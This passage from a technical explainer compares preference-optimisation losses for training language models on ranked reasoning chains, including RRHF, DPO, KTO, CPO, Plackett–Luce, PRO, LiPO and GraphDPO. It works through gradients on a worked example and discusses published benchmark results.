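Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on human preferences and then uses an algorithm called PPO to make a language model earn high rewards. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, proposed a simpler alternative. RRHF takes several responses to one prompt, each with a reward $r$ from a person or a reward model, and applies a hinge loss to their scores:

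$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; s_i - s_j)$$

Only the order of the rewards matters, so labeling each chain as correct or wrong is enough. In the running example, p1 already outscores both wrong chains, so its pairs add nothing to the loss. p2 trails n1 by 0.4 and n2 by 0.1, which makes the loss 0.5. Every misordered pair has a gradient of −1 on the correct chain and +1 on the wrong one, regardless of the gap between their scores. The total gradient is therefore −2 on p2, +1 on n1 and +1 on n2.

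The hinge loss becomes zero as soon as a pair is in the right order, even if the margin is tiny. Earlier work on summarisation had required a minimum margin that grew with the difference in rank. Yuan and colleagues dropped this requirement because they got good results without it and the margin took time to tune.

RRHF also adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the response with the highest reward. This loss sums over tokens, so for a 100-token response its gradient with respect to the average log-probability is −100, compared with a gradient of magnitude 1 from each misordered pair. But multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 made results worse in the paper's preliminary experiments. Binary labels also produce a tie for the highest reward, and RRHF has no rule for choosing between p1 and p2.

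On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with RRHF earned the same average reward as one trained with PPO. Human raters preferred the RRHF model's response in 27 comparisons and the PPO model's in 25, with 48 ties. RRHF needs one or two models in memory during training, while PPO needs four. These results are weak evidence about reasoning, which Wang and colleagues later found that RRHF seriously harmed.

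The logistic loss replaces the hinge's sharp corner with a smooth curve. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another is $\sigma$(difference in scores), with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss is the negative log-probability that the correct chain wins, and it needs just one pair:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{wrong}}) = \log\left(1 + e^{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

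The gradient is $-w$ on the correct chain and $+w$ on the wrong one, where $w = \sigma(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}})$. The weight $w$ is 0.5 when the scores tie, and it approaches 1 when the wrong chain's score is much higher and 0 when it is much lower. The losses over the four pairs in the example add up to 2.81.

The weight never reaches zero, so the logistic loss keeps widening margins that already have the right sign. It also gives these four pairs similar weights, from 0.40 to 0.60, because average log-probabilities differ by only a few tenths. Multiplying every margin by 10 would spread the weights from 0.02 to 0.98.

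Wang and colleagues put all the pairs for a question inside one logarithm:

$$L_{\text{pool}} = \log\left[1 + \sum_{p}\sum_{n} e^{s_n - s_p}\right]$$

Here $p$ runs over the correct chains and $n$ over the wrong ones, and the loss needs at least one of each. With a single correct chain, this is InfoNCE, a common loss for training a model to pick one correct item out of several. In the example, the four exponentials are 0.90, 0.67, 1.49 and 1.11, so the loss is log 5.17, or 1.64. A pair's weight is its exponential divided by 5.17.

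| Loss | Value | Gradient on p1 | on p2 | on n1 | on n2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRHF | 0.50 | 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Logistic, summed over pairs | 2.81 | −0.88 | −1.12 | +1.07 | +0.93 |
| Pooled | 1.64 | −0.30 | −0.50 | +0.46 | +0.34 |

The pooled loss pushes hardest on the lowest-scoring correct chain and the highest-scoring wrong one. The double sum factors into a sum over wrong chains times a sum over correct chains, so each correct chain's share of the upward push depends only on the scores of the correct chains. Here, p2 gets 62% of the push and p1 gets 38%.

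Pooling also limits the influence of any one question, because the weights of its pairs always sum to less than 1. With the summed logistic loss, a question with 1,024 pairs would get about 16 times the total weight of a question with 63 pairs at similar margins.

But the pooled loss is slow to stop pushing scores apart. With three correct and three wrong chains, the total weight falls to 0.1 only when all nine margins reach about 4.4. No chain can score above zero, so every wrong chain would need a score below −4.4, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1%. The wrong chains came from the model itself and are mostly fluent text, so continuing to push them towards such scores can damage the model's ability to write.

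### DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the logistic loss but changes the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF gives the language model:

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}[r(c)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model: KL is the average, over the model's own responses, of $\log P(c) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(c)$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective has a known form, in which $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for a question sum to one:

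$$P^*(c) = \frac{1}{Z} P_{\text{ref}}(c)\, e^{r(c)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(c) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(c)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c)} + \beta \log Z$. Computing $Z$ would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a question and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and replaced $P^*$ with the model in training:

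$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(c_{\text{correct}}) - \rho(c_{\text{wrong}})]\big), \qquad \rho(c) = \log \frac{P(c)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c)}$$

DPO instead uses the log-ratio $\rho$ as the score, computed from summed log-probabilities without dividing by length. Like the logistic loss, it needs pairs, but it also needs the reference model's log-probability for each chain. The gradient with respect to a chain's summed log-probability has magnitude $\beta$ times the pair's weight and is negative for the correct chain and positive for the wrong one.

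When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. All four pairs in the running example then have a loss of log 2 and a weight of 0.5, for a total loss of 2.77. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, each correct chain gets a gradient of −0.1 and each wrong chain +0.1. DPO therefore starts by pushing equally hard on p1 and n2, which the model already orders correctly, and on p2 and n1, which it doesn't. Later, the weight decreases most for the pairs whose margin has grown most since the start.

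Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they removed this weighting. They tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to six billion parameters.

Human raters sometimes disagree about which response is better, so the loss has its minimum at a finite margin. An answer checker always ranks the correct chain higher, so no finite margin minimizes the loss, and both DPO and the plain logistic loss keep pushing the margin up. The weight on each pair shrinks as its margin grows, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

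### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. Their loss takes one chain at a time with a good or bad label. It borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho(c) - z_0))] & \text{if } c \text{ is correct} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho(c)))] & \text{if } c \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

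The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. The reference point $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, and is treated as a constant in training. Measuring the divergence properly would require sampling from the model at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each question in a batch with a response to a different question, average the log-ratios, and set the result to zero if it is negative. If the model makes all kinds of text more likely, $z_0$ rises too, and the correct chains gain nothing.

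At the start of training, all the log-ratios and $z_0$ are zero. Each chain in the running example has a loss of 0.5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the gradient on its summed log-probability is −0.025 or +0.025. This is the largest gradient magnitude KTO can produce at these settings. The gradient shrinks when a chain moves far in either the desired or the wrong direction, whereas DPO's gradient grows when a pair moves in the wrong direction.

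Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against bad labels, since an example labelled good may be mislabelled if its log-ratio is very negative. However, KTO can also ignore hard examples whose labels are correct. The protection is also absent at the start of training, when every chain has a log-ratio of zero, so a chain labelled "correct" because of a lucky shortcut still gets a full-strength update.

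For reasoning data, KTO has the practical advantage that it can also use questions whose sampled chains are all correct or all wrong. One label may then greatly outnumber the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ count the good and bad examples. If four chains in five are correct and $\lambda_D = 1$, then $\lambda_U$ should be between about 2.7 and 4. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make large reasoning models more factual, describes KTO as robust to label imbalance.

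Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by training a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and testing it on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy was 39.0% before preference training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when it was given only one response per prompt, which removed every pair. Accuracy was only 42.5% when they replaced KTO's curve with $\log \sigma$, whose gradient does not fade on examples the model gets badly wrong. Much of KTO's gain therefore seems to come from its gradient fading at both ends of the curve.

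However, UltraFeedback doesn't label chains by whether their answers are correct, so this isn't a test of KTO on the data described here. KTO's advantage over DPO also depends on the setting. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 25.1% for DPO and 17.4% for KTO on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark where a judge model compares responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that no single loss is best everywhere.

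### Average, sum or log-ratio

Suppose p1 and n2 have 100 tokens each, and p2 and n1 have 50. The summed log-probabilities are then −40 for p1, −45 for p2, −25 for n1 and −80 for n2.

| Pair | Margin of averages | Margin of sums | Margin of log-ratios at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 and n1 | +0.1 | −15 | 0 |
| p1 and n2 | +0.4 | +40 | 0 |
| p2 and n1 | −0.4 | −20 | 0 |
| p2 and n2 | −0.1 | +35 | 0 |

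Averages and sums each rank two pairs correctly, but only one pair is correct under both. The sum ranks n1 above p1 because n1 is short, and p2 above n2 because n2 is long. Log-ratios start out equal regardless of length.

The score also changes how the loss behaves. With summed scores, the logistic loss for the four pairs is 35 and every weight is almost 0 or 1, so the loss acts like a hinge loss, while with averaged scores the weights hardly differ. A value of $\beta$ that suits one score can therefore be useless for another. Wang and colleagues write DPO with averages in their appendix and argue that its usual small $\beta$ also weakens learning from correct chains. For a pair of 50-token chains, a gain of 12 in the summed margin is a gain of 0.24 in the average. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.23 on sums, but only to 0.49 on averages. They didn't run DPO, so their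 criticism applies to a version whose scale is very different from the original's.

Sums and log-ratios also avoid the damage that length normalisation can do to an opening shared by a correct and a wrong chain. They weight every token's gradient equally across the pair, so the gradients on the shared tokens cancel exactly.

Log-ratios can still produce a length effect during training. If the model raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio rises by 1 for a 100-token chain and by 0.5 for a 50-token chain. When correct chains are longer, this lowers the DPO loss without teaching the model anything about correctness. When wrong chains are longer, lowering every token's log-probability has the same effect. Such uniform changes do not affect margins computed from per-token averages.

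SimPO, another preference method, uses average log-probability with no reference model, which saves memory. *ξ-DPO* (2026) warns that simply deleting the reference from DPO unbalances the preferred and rejected responses. The measured effect of omitting the reference varies. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO scored 47.5% on GSM8K without a reference model and 53.5% with one, although they also changed $\lambda_D$. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO scored 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above DPO's 25.1%. When the chains are fixed, saving memory is a weak reason to drop the reference model, because its log-probabilities can be computed once before training.

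### When DPO still prefers the worse answer

A log-ratio measures improvement over the reference, so a model can improve on a pair and still have it in the wrong order. For example, p2 and n1 both have 50 tokens, so length does not affect the comparison. The reference gives them summed log-probabilities of −45 and −25, a margin of −20. Suppose training moves them to −38 and −30. The margin has improved by 12, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26, but the model is still about 3,000 times more likely to write the wrong chain. The pair's weight has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.23, and it will be 0.12 when the two chains are equally likely.

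Yang and colleagues call the region where this happens the undesirable solution space. In this region, the margin of summed log-probabilities, $\delta$, is negative but higher than the reference model's margin, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$. They also show that as $\beta$ grows, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches the hinge loss $\max(0, \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta)$. DPO's target margin is therefore the reference model's margin, even when that margin is negative.

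From this they argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under an assumption that Rafailov and colleagues left unstated: the model that is optimal under the RLHF objective must itself prefer the better response. The margin of that optimal model is

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse})}{\beta}$$

The assumption holds only if the reward difference outweighs the reference model's error. For p2 and n1 with $\beta = 0.1$, the difference must exceed 2, which under the Bradley–Terry model means raters prefer p2 to n1 more than 88% of the time.

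The formula is right, but it doesn't support the claim about equivalence. Chen and colleagues had shown in 2024 that perfectly optimised DPO and RLHF reach the same margin, whatever its sign, if the data contain the true proportions of rater preferences. If 75% of raters prefer p2, both methods give a margin of about −9, so both still favour n1. Ethayarajh and colleagues had also proved that an optimal DPO model can favour the response that only a minority prefers.

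In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the step from RLHF to DPO is valid for either sign. They argue that the two differ because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so its optimum is infinite, while the RLHF optimum is finite. But this is true of any pair that always gets the same label, including pairs that satisfy their assumption. The assumption identifies whether the optimum that DPO and RLHF share puts the better response first.

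With labels from an answer checker, the correct chain is always preferred, so DPO's optimum has the right order. But a pair's weight in the gradient can become small before training corrects its order. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong order. When they ranked pairs by summed log-probabilities, one DPO-trained model, Zephyr 7B, ordered 42% correctly, although perfect optimisation would have given 99% at the median setting of $\beta$.

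Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in a chat preference dataset violate their assumption, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward difference was 0.02 (0.20 after dividing by $\beta$), which under Bradley–Terry would mean that raters preferred the better response 50.5% of the time. The reference margins had a standard deviation of about 47, so the rewards could correct almost none of the reference's rankings, and the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. Chen and colleagues instead measured preference strength by the share of raters who preferred a response, and concluded nearly the opposite, that an ideal optimum would rank most pairs correctly.

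The proposed correction, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for a positive margin to the RLHF objective. In the loss, this becomes an extra amount that the model has to overcome:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta(\delta - \delta_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{better})} + \frac{1}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{worse})}\right]\right)$$

If $\gamma$ is large enough, the optimum prefers the better response in every pair. But the formula can't be used as written for long responses. A 100-token chain with a score of −0.4 has probability $e^{-40}$, so with the recommended $\gamma = 0.25$ the extra term would be around 6 × 10^16 and the weight would stay at 1 indefinitely. In Yang and colleagues' own analysis of the hinge limit, the extra term is the much smaller $2\gamma/\beta$, its value when both probabilities equal 1.

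CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. Damaging the reference model first, by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, made the gap much larger. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and CPO between 24.3% and 27.6%. Another experiment removed only the negative targets from standard DPO, by setting every negative reference margin to zero. This version scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Negative targets therefore can't fully explain CPO's advantage, and the additional margin probably also helps.

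A second version, E-CPOC, requires a minimum margin $\gamma$ for every pair. It subtracts $\beta\Phi$ inside the sigmoid, where $\Phi = \frac{1}{\tau}\log(1 + e^{\tau(\gamma - \delta_{\text{ref}})})$ and $\tau$ controls the smoothness. For p2 and n1 with $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, $\Phi$ is almost exactly 21. This cancels the reference margin of −20 and leaves $-\log \sigma(\beta(\delta - 1))$, an ordinary logistic loss on summed log-probabilities with a target of 1. When the reference already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, $\Phi$ is close to zero and the loss is nearly plain DPO. Yang and colleagues give proofs for E-CPOC but leave experiments to future work.

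## Listwise losses

Splitting the four chains in the running example into correct and wrong gives four pairs to rank. Ordering them from best to worst gives six, because it also compares p1 with p2 and n1 with n2. The extra comparisons help if a judge has read the steps. For example, if p2 is the 3 × 8 shortcut, the judge can rank it below p1, even though both chains have the same answer label.

With answer labels alone, p1 ties with p2 and n1 ties with n2. Several listwise losses need a complete order, so the programmer has to break these ties, for instance by the order in which the model sampled the chains. The resulting comparisons contain no information about reasoning, but the loss treats them the same as those based on the labels.

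### Choosing the best remaining chain

The standard listwise loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best chain, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one chain is left. At each stage, the probability of picking a chain is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is its score. If $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the chain in position $k$ of the desired order, the probability of that order is the product over the stages:

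$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{(j)}}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two chains there is only one stage, so the formula reduces to the pairwise logistic loss. The calculation for the order p1, p2, n1, n2 follows.

| Stage | Chains available | Right choice | Its probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | p1, p2, n1, n2 | p1 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
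| 2 | p2, n1, n2 | p2 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| 3 | n1, n2 | n1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The total loss is 2.99, which corresponds to a probability of 5.0%. A model with equal scores for all four chains would give every order a probability of 1/24, or 4.2%.

The gradients at each stage follow the same rule as those on token logits in supervised fine-tuning, with the chain that should win in place of the reference token. They lower a chain in the middle of the order while better chains are still available, and raise it at its own stage. For p2, the gradient is +0.19 at the first stage and −0.72 at the second, a net of −0.53. For n1, the three stages give +0.28, +0.41 and −0.43, a net of +0.27. The last chain, n2, has no stage of its own, and its net gradient is +0.94.

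Reversing the arbitrary order of the two wrong chains changes the gradient on n1 from +0.27 to +1.27 and the gradient on n2 from +0.94 to −0.06. The loss now pushes n2 up slightly instead of pushing it down hard, though neither chain has changed. Breaking ties at random each time stops the model from learning one arbitrary order, but it adds noise and pulls the scores of tied chains together.

*Mult-DPO* (2026), a method for recommender systems, starts from the principled alternative of adding up the probabilities of all the orders that agree with the split. The example has four such orders. Once both correct chains are picked, the probabilities of the possible orders of the wrong chains sum to 1, so the total is the probability of picking both correct chains before any wrong one. That probability is 16.1%, which gives a loss of 1.82. Computing the sum directly quickly becomes impractical,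 since 32 correct chains have about 10^35 possible orders.

*STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first Plackett–Luce stage when the labels identify just the best response. The resulting loss has the same form as the pooled loss if only one chain is correct. If p1 and p2 are both correct and p1 is labeled best, it would push p2 down along with the incorrect chains.

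### Listwise DPO, PRO, LiPO and the ranked pooled loss

Rafailov and colleagues give a listwise form of DPO in an appendix. It is the Plackett–Luce loss with $s$ replaced by $\beta\rho$, the scaled log-ratio to the reference model. The unknown constant $Z$ appears in every exponential at a given stage, so it cancels as it does for pairs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) extends the derivation to SimPO.

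All log-ratios are zero when training starts, so the size of each push depends only on a chain's position. With eight chains, the gradients on $\beta\rho$ from best to worst are −0.88, −0.73, −0.57, −0.37, −0.12, +0.22, +0.72 and +1.72. The loss raises the first five chains and lowers the other three, with about 65% of the total downward push on the worst chain. The initial push on the worst chain grows with the length of the list. It equals $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$, which reaches 3.7 for 64 chains, while the upward push on the best chain can't exceed 1.

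Position alone is a crude guide to how bad a chain is. Preference ranking optimisation, or PRO, which *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduced, also uses the size of the difference in reward. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with $r_i$ for the reward of chain $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{PRO}} = \sum_i \log\Big[1 + \sum_{j \prec i} e^{\tau_{ij}s_j - \tau_i^{\max}s_i}\Big], \qquad \tau_{ij} = r_i - r_j$$

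The inner sum covers the chains worse than $i$, and $\tau_i^{\max}$ is the largest of their reward gaps. Wang and colleagues call $\tau$ a dynamic temperature. It multiplies the score, so a small reward gap produces a small update.

This works as intended for a pair, but in a longer list the scale of the rewards can put the pushes in the wrong order. Suppose the rewards of p1, p2, n1 and n2 are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. At the first stage, the downward pushes on p2, n1 and n2 are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.15, so worse chains are pushed down harder, as they should be. If the same judge uses a ten-point scale and gives 9, 7, 4 and 1, the pushes become 1.14, 1.42 and 0.05. The second-best chain is then pushed down about 25 times as hard as the worst. This happens because average log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by a large gap makes its exponential tiny.

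PRO also differs from the other losses here because its gradients don't cancel. The better chain's score has the largest multiplier, so raising all scores together reduces the loss. This may partly explain why PRO harmed reasoning less than RRHF did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

A different weighting comes from search engines, where an error on the first result matters more than one on the fiftieth. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, applied it to language models. Their loss, LiPO-λ, is a logistic loss over all pairs in which chain $i$ has a higher label than chain $j$, with a weight on each pair:

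$$L_{\lambda} = \sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij}\log(1+e^{s_j-s_i}), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi$ is a label between 0 and 1, and $k$ is the chain's current position when chains are sorted by the model's scores. The first factor is zero for ties. The second is 0.50 for a pair in first and third place, but 0.07 for a pair in third and fourth.

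The weight measures how much swapping two chains would change a standard measure of ranking quality, whether or not their order is wrong. In the example, the model currently orders the chains p1, n1, n2, p2. The worst error is that p2 comes last, but pairs near the bottom get little weight and the pair with p1 pushes p2's score down, so p2's net gradient is almost zero. In LiPO the scores are log-ratios, so all chains tie at the start of training and their positions are arbitrary.

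The ranked pooled loss of Wang and colleagues extends their earlier sum to every pair with a better and a worse chain:

$$L_{\text{ranked}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{i \succ j} e^{s_j - s_i}\Big]$$

The loss equals 1.87 for the example. The pair furthest from the right order, p2 and n1, gets the largest weight, 0.23. Tied pairs drop out of the sum, and only the sign of a reward gap affects the loss, not its size.

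The table compares the gradients, always using the rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 as labels and average log-probabilities as scores. A negative gradient raises the chain's average log-probability.

| Loss | p1 | p2 | n1 | n2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plackett–Luce | −0.69 | −0.53 | +0.27 | +0.94 |
| PRO | −0.60 | −0.37 | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| LiPO-λ | −0.31 | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Ranked pooled | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.25 | +0.39 |

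All four push n2 down hardest, although the model already scores it below n1, so they carry the same risk as the pooled loss.

### Preference graphs

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid made-up comparisons by representing the labels as a graph. Each chain is a point, an arrow runs from every chain to each chain that is strictly worse, and tied chains have no arrow between them. Their method, GraphDPO, has one term for each chain with something below it:

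$$\ell_i = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{j \prec i} e^{s_j - s_i}\Big]$$

The loss is the average of these terms, with $\beta\rho$ as the score. If no two chains tie, it equals the Plackett–Luce loss divided by the number of stages. With answer labels, each term compares one correct chain with all the wrong ones and no other correct ones. With average log-probabilities again, the terms in the example are 0.95 for p1 and 1.28 for p2, and the gradients on p1, p2, n1 and n2 are −0.31, −0.36, +0.38 and +0.28.

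The objective is less new than it looks from the graph. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote listwise DPO as a sum over strictly worse chains, and their formula, taken literally, has the same terms as this objective.

Graphs with more levels arise in programming, where a program can pass only some of its tests. In an example from Liu, Sun and colleagues, two of eight programs pass every test, three pass 60% and three pass none. When all scores are equal, the gradient before averaging is −0.86 for each program in the top group, −0.46 for each in the middle and +1.04 for each at the bottom. The loss lowers the middle group's scores relative to the best programs and raises them, more strongly, relative to the worst. A Plackett–Luce loss would have to put the three failures in some order, giving them gradients of +0.22, +0.72 and +1.72.

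### Pairwise and listwise training compared

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested these losses on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and APPS (a programming benchmark). They trained two four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one for mathematics and one for programming, on eight sampled responses per question. The Plackett–Luce row is the baseline they call PRO. SWEPO contrasts a weighted group of good responses with a group of bad ones.

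| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| SWEPO | 91.3% | 85.0% | 67.4% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |
| GraphDPO with a reference solution | 92.8% | 88.9% | 73.8% |

GraphDPO scored highest on all three benchmarks, but the table doesn't show whether listwise training beats pairwise training, because DPO used only the best and worst of the eight responses. The natural comparison, a pairwise loss over every correct-wrong pair, is missing. Even with the advantage of training on more of the responses, Plackett–Luce gained 1.8 points over DPO on GSM8K and essentially nothing on the other two.

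The strongest evidence concerns ties. Liu, Sun and colleagues also trained on GSM8K with just two responses per question. With two responses, GraphDPO and Plackett–Luce are the same loss when one is correct and the other wrong, and they differ only when the responses are tied, meaning both have the same label. GraphDPO reached 88.8% accuracy, against 86.7% for Plackett–Luce. Before this training, the model answered 80.9% of the test questions correctly, so if the training questions were about as easy, at least 69% of the pairs were ties. We would expect a gap like this if ranking tied responses does harm, but it comes from a single training run for each loss.

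GraphDPO improved to 92.0% with four responses and 92.4% with eight, while Plackett–Luce got 88.3% and 88.7%. Including the reference solution as the top candidate helped most when there were few responses, adding 3.0 points with two and 0.3 with eight.

The untrained model scored only 32.8% on MATH-500, where Peng and colleagues measured 91.4% for the larger Qwen3-8B. Liu, Sun and colleagues capped training responses at 2,000 tokens, less than half Qwen3-8B's average. If the same cap applied in testing, many responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer, and part of every method's gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

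APPS is the only one of the three where the graph can have more than two levels. Before training, the eight programs reached three or more levels on only 17.8% of 400 sampled problems. On more than half, all eight had the same pass rate, which leaves nothing to rank. GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model grew from 16.8 points on the problems with the fewest levels to 25.9 with three levels and 36.2 with four or more. Liu, Sun and colleagues credit the graph structure, but the last group has only 13 problems, and the comparison is with the untrained model rather than another loss. Any training might help more on problems where the programs' pass rates vary this much.

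Wang and colleagues didn't measure the value of the ordering either, because they trained on GSM8K-RANK with ChatGPT's ratings but not on the same questions with correct-wrong labels.

Liu, Qin and colleagues made the fairer comparison, though not on reasoning tasks. They sampled eight responses per prompt, compared every pair with a reward model, and used all the pairs in the pairwise losses. A judge model chose summaries from a 770-million-parameter T5 model over the reference summaries 67.1% of the time after training with pairwise DPO, 67.1% with listwise DPO and 68.3% with LiPO-λ. On dialogue, the rates were 44.8%, 43.3% and 47.9%. With an 11-billion-parameter model, LiPO-λ led pairwise DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

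Human raters saw a larger difference on summaries, choosing LiPO-λ's output as the best of three in 40% of cases, against 19% for pairwise DPO and 16% for listwise DPO. Liu, Qin and colleagues argue that Plackett–Luce falls short because it ignores label values, treating labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. That explanation gives little reason to expect the same gain on chains with only answer labels, which have no finer values to use.

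### Whether training produces the intended order

Better answers don't prove that a model has learned the ordering. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested this directly by measuring ranking accuracy, their counterpart of assessment accuracy for chat models. For a dataset with four responses per prompt, they counted a prompt as correct only if the model ranked all four in the right order. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets.

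They then trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked how each model ordered individual pairs. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. It mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order.

Much of this is due to the reference model. If it favours the rejected response by $c$ in summed log-probability, Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For p2 and n1 in the 50-token example, $c$ is 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the order changes. For $c = 50$, it has to fall below 0.007. The hardest pairs tended to have much longer responses, so long chains of thought will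 probably be harder to rank correctly.

Listwise DPO and GraphDPO have the same problem because they also rank chains by log-ratios. Liu, Sun and colleagues prove that once a chain's term falls below log 2, its score exceeds that of every chain it should rank above. But that score is a log-ratio, so the model may still be more likely to write a worse chain.

Losses on average log-probabilities don't have this problem, and they do change how models rank responses. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 7B on GSM8K-RANK, then sampled new correct and wrong chains for the training questions. Assessment accuracy was 68.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 87.4% with RRHF, 86.6% with PRO and 88.9% with the ranked pooled loss. The three models trained with ranking losses nevertheless became worse at answering test questions. Comparing these results with Chen and colleagues' doesn't isolate the effect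 of the reference model, because the data, models and measure of likelihood also differ.

Later work attributes the difficulty to different causes. Yang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of DPO again points to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that the labels can also be insufficient. When raters are of different types, pairwise comparisons don't determine the ranking by average reward unless the data record which type of rater made each one. An answer checker avoids this problem, but an ordering pooled from several judges with different standards may not.

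## Why lowering the scores of wrong chains can damage the model

Wang and colleagues trained four Llama models on GSM8K-RANK, their set of 1,000 questions with eight rated chains each, and tested them on GSM8K. Adding RRHF or PRO to supervised fine-tuning made every model worse.

| Training | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 24.8% |
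| with RRHF | 7.5% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| with PRO | 18.7% | 20.3% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 21.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 25.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds the model's own good chains to the training data and discards the rest. It improved every model, so the sampled chains weren't harmful in themselves. The damage seems to come from lowering the scores of the worse ones.

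### Better rankings and worse answers

For Llama 7B, the gain in assessment accuracy came with lower task accuracy and less probable correct chains.

| Training | Task accuracy | Assessment accuracy | Perplexity of correct chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | 68.7% | 1.60 |
| with RRHF | 7.5% | 87.4% | 1.80 |
| with PRO | 18.7% | 86.6% | 2.34 |
| with the ranked pooled loss | 7.0% | 88.9% | 7.81 |

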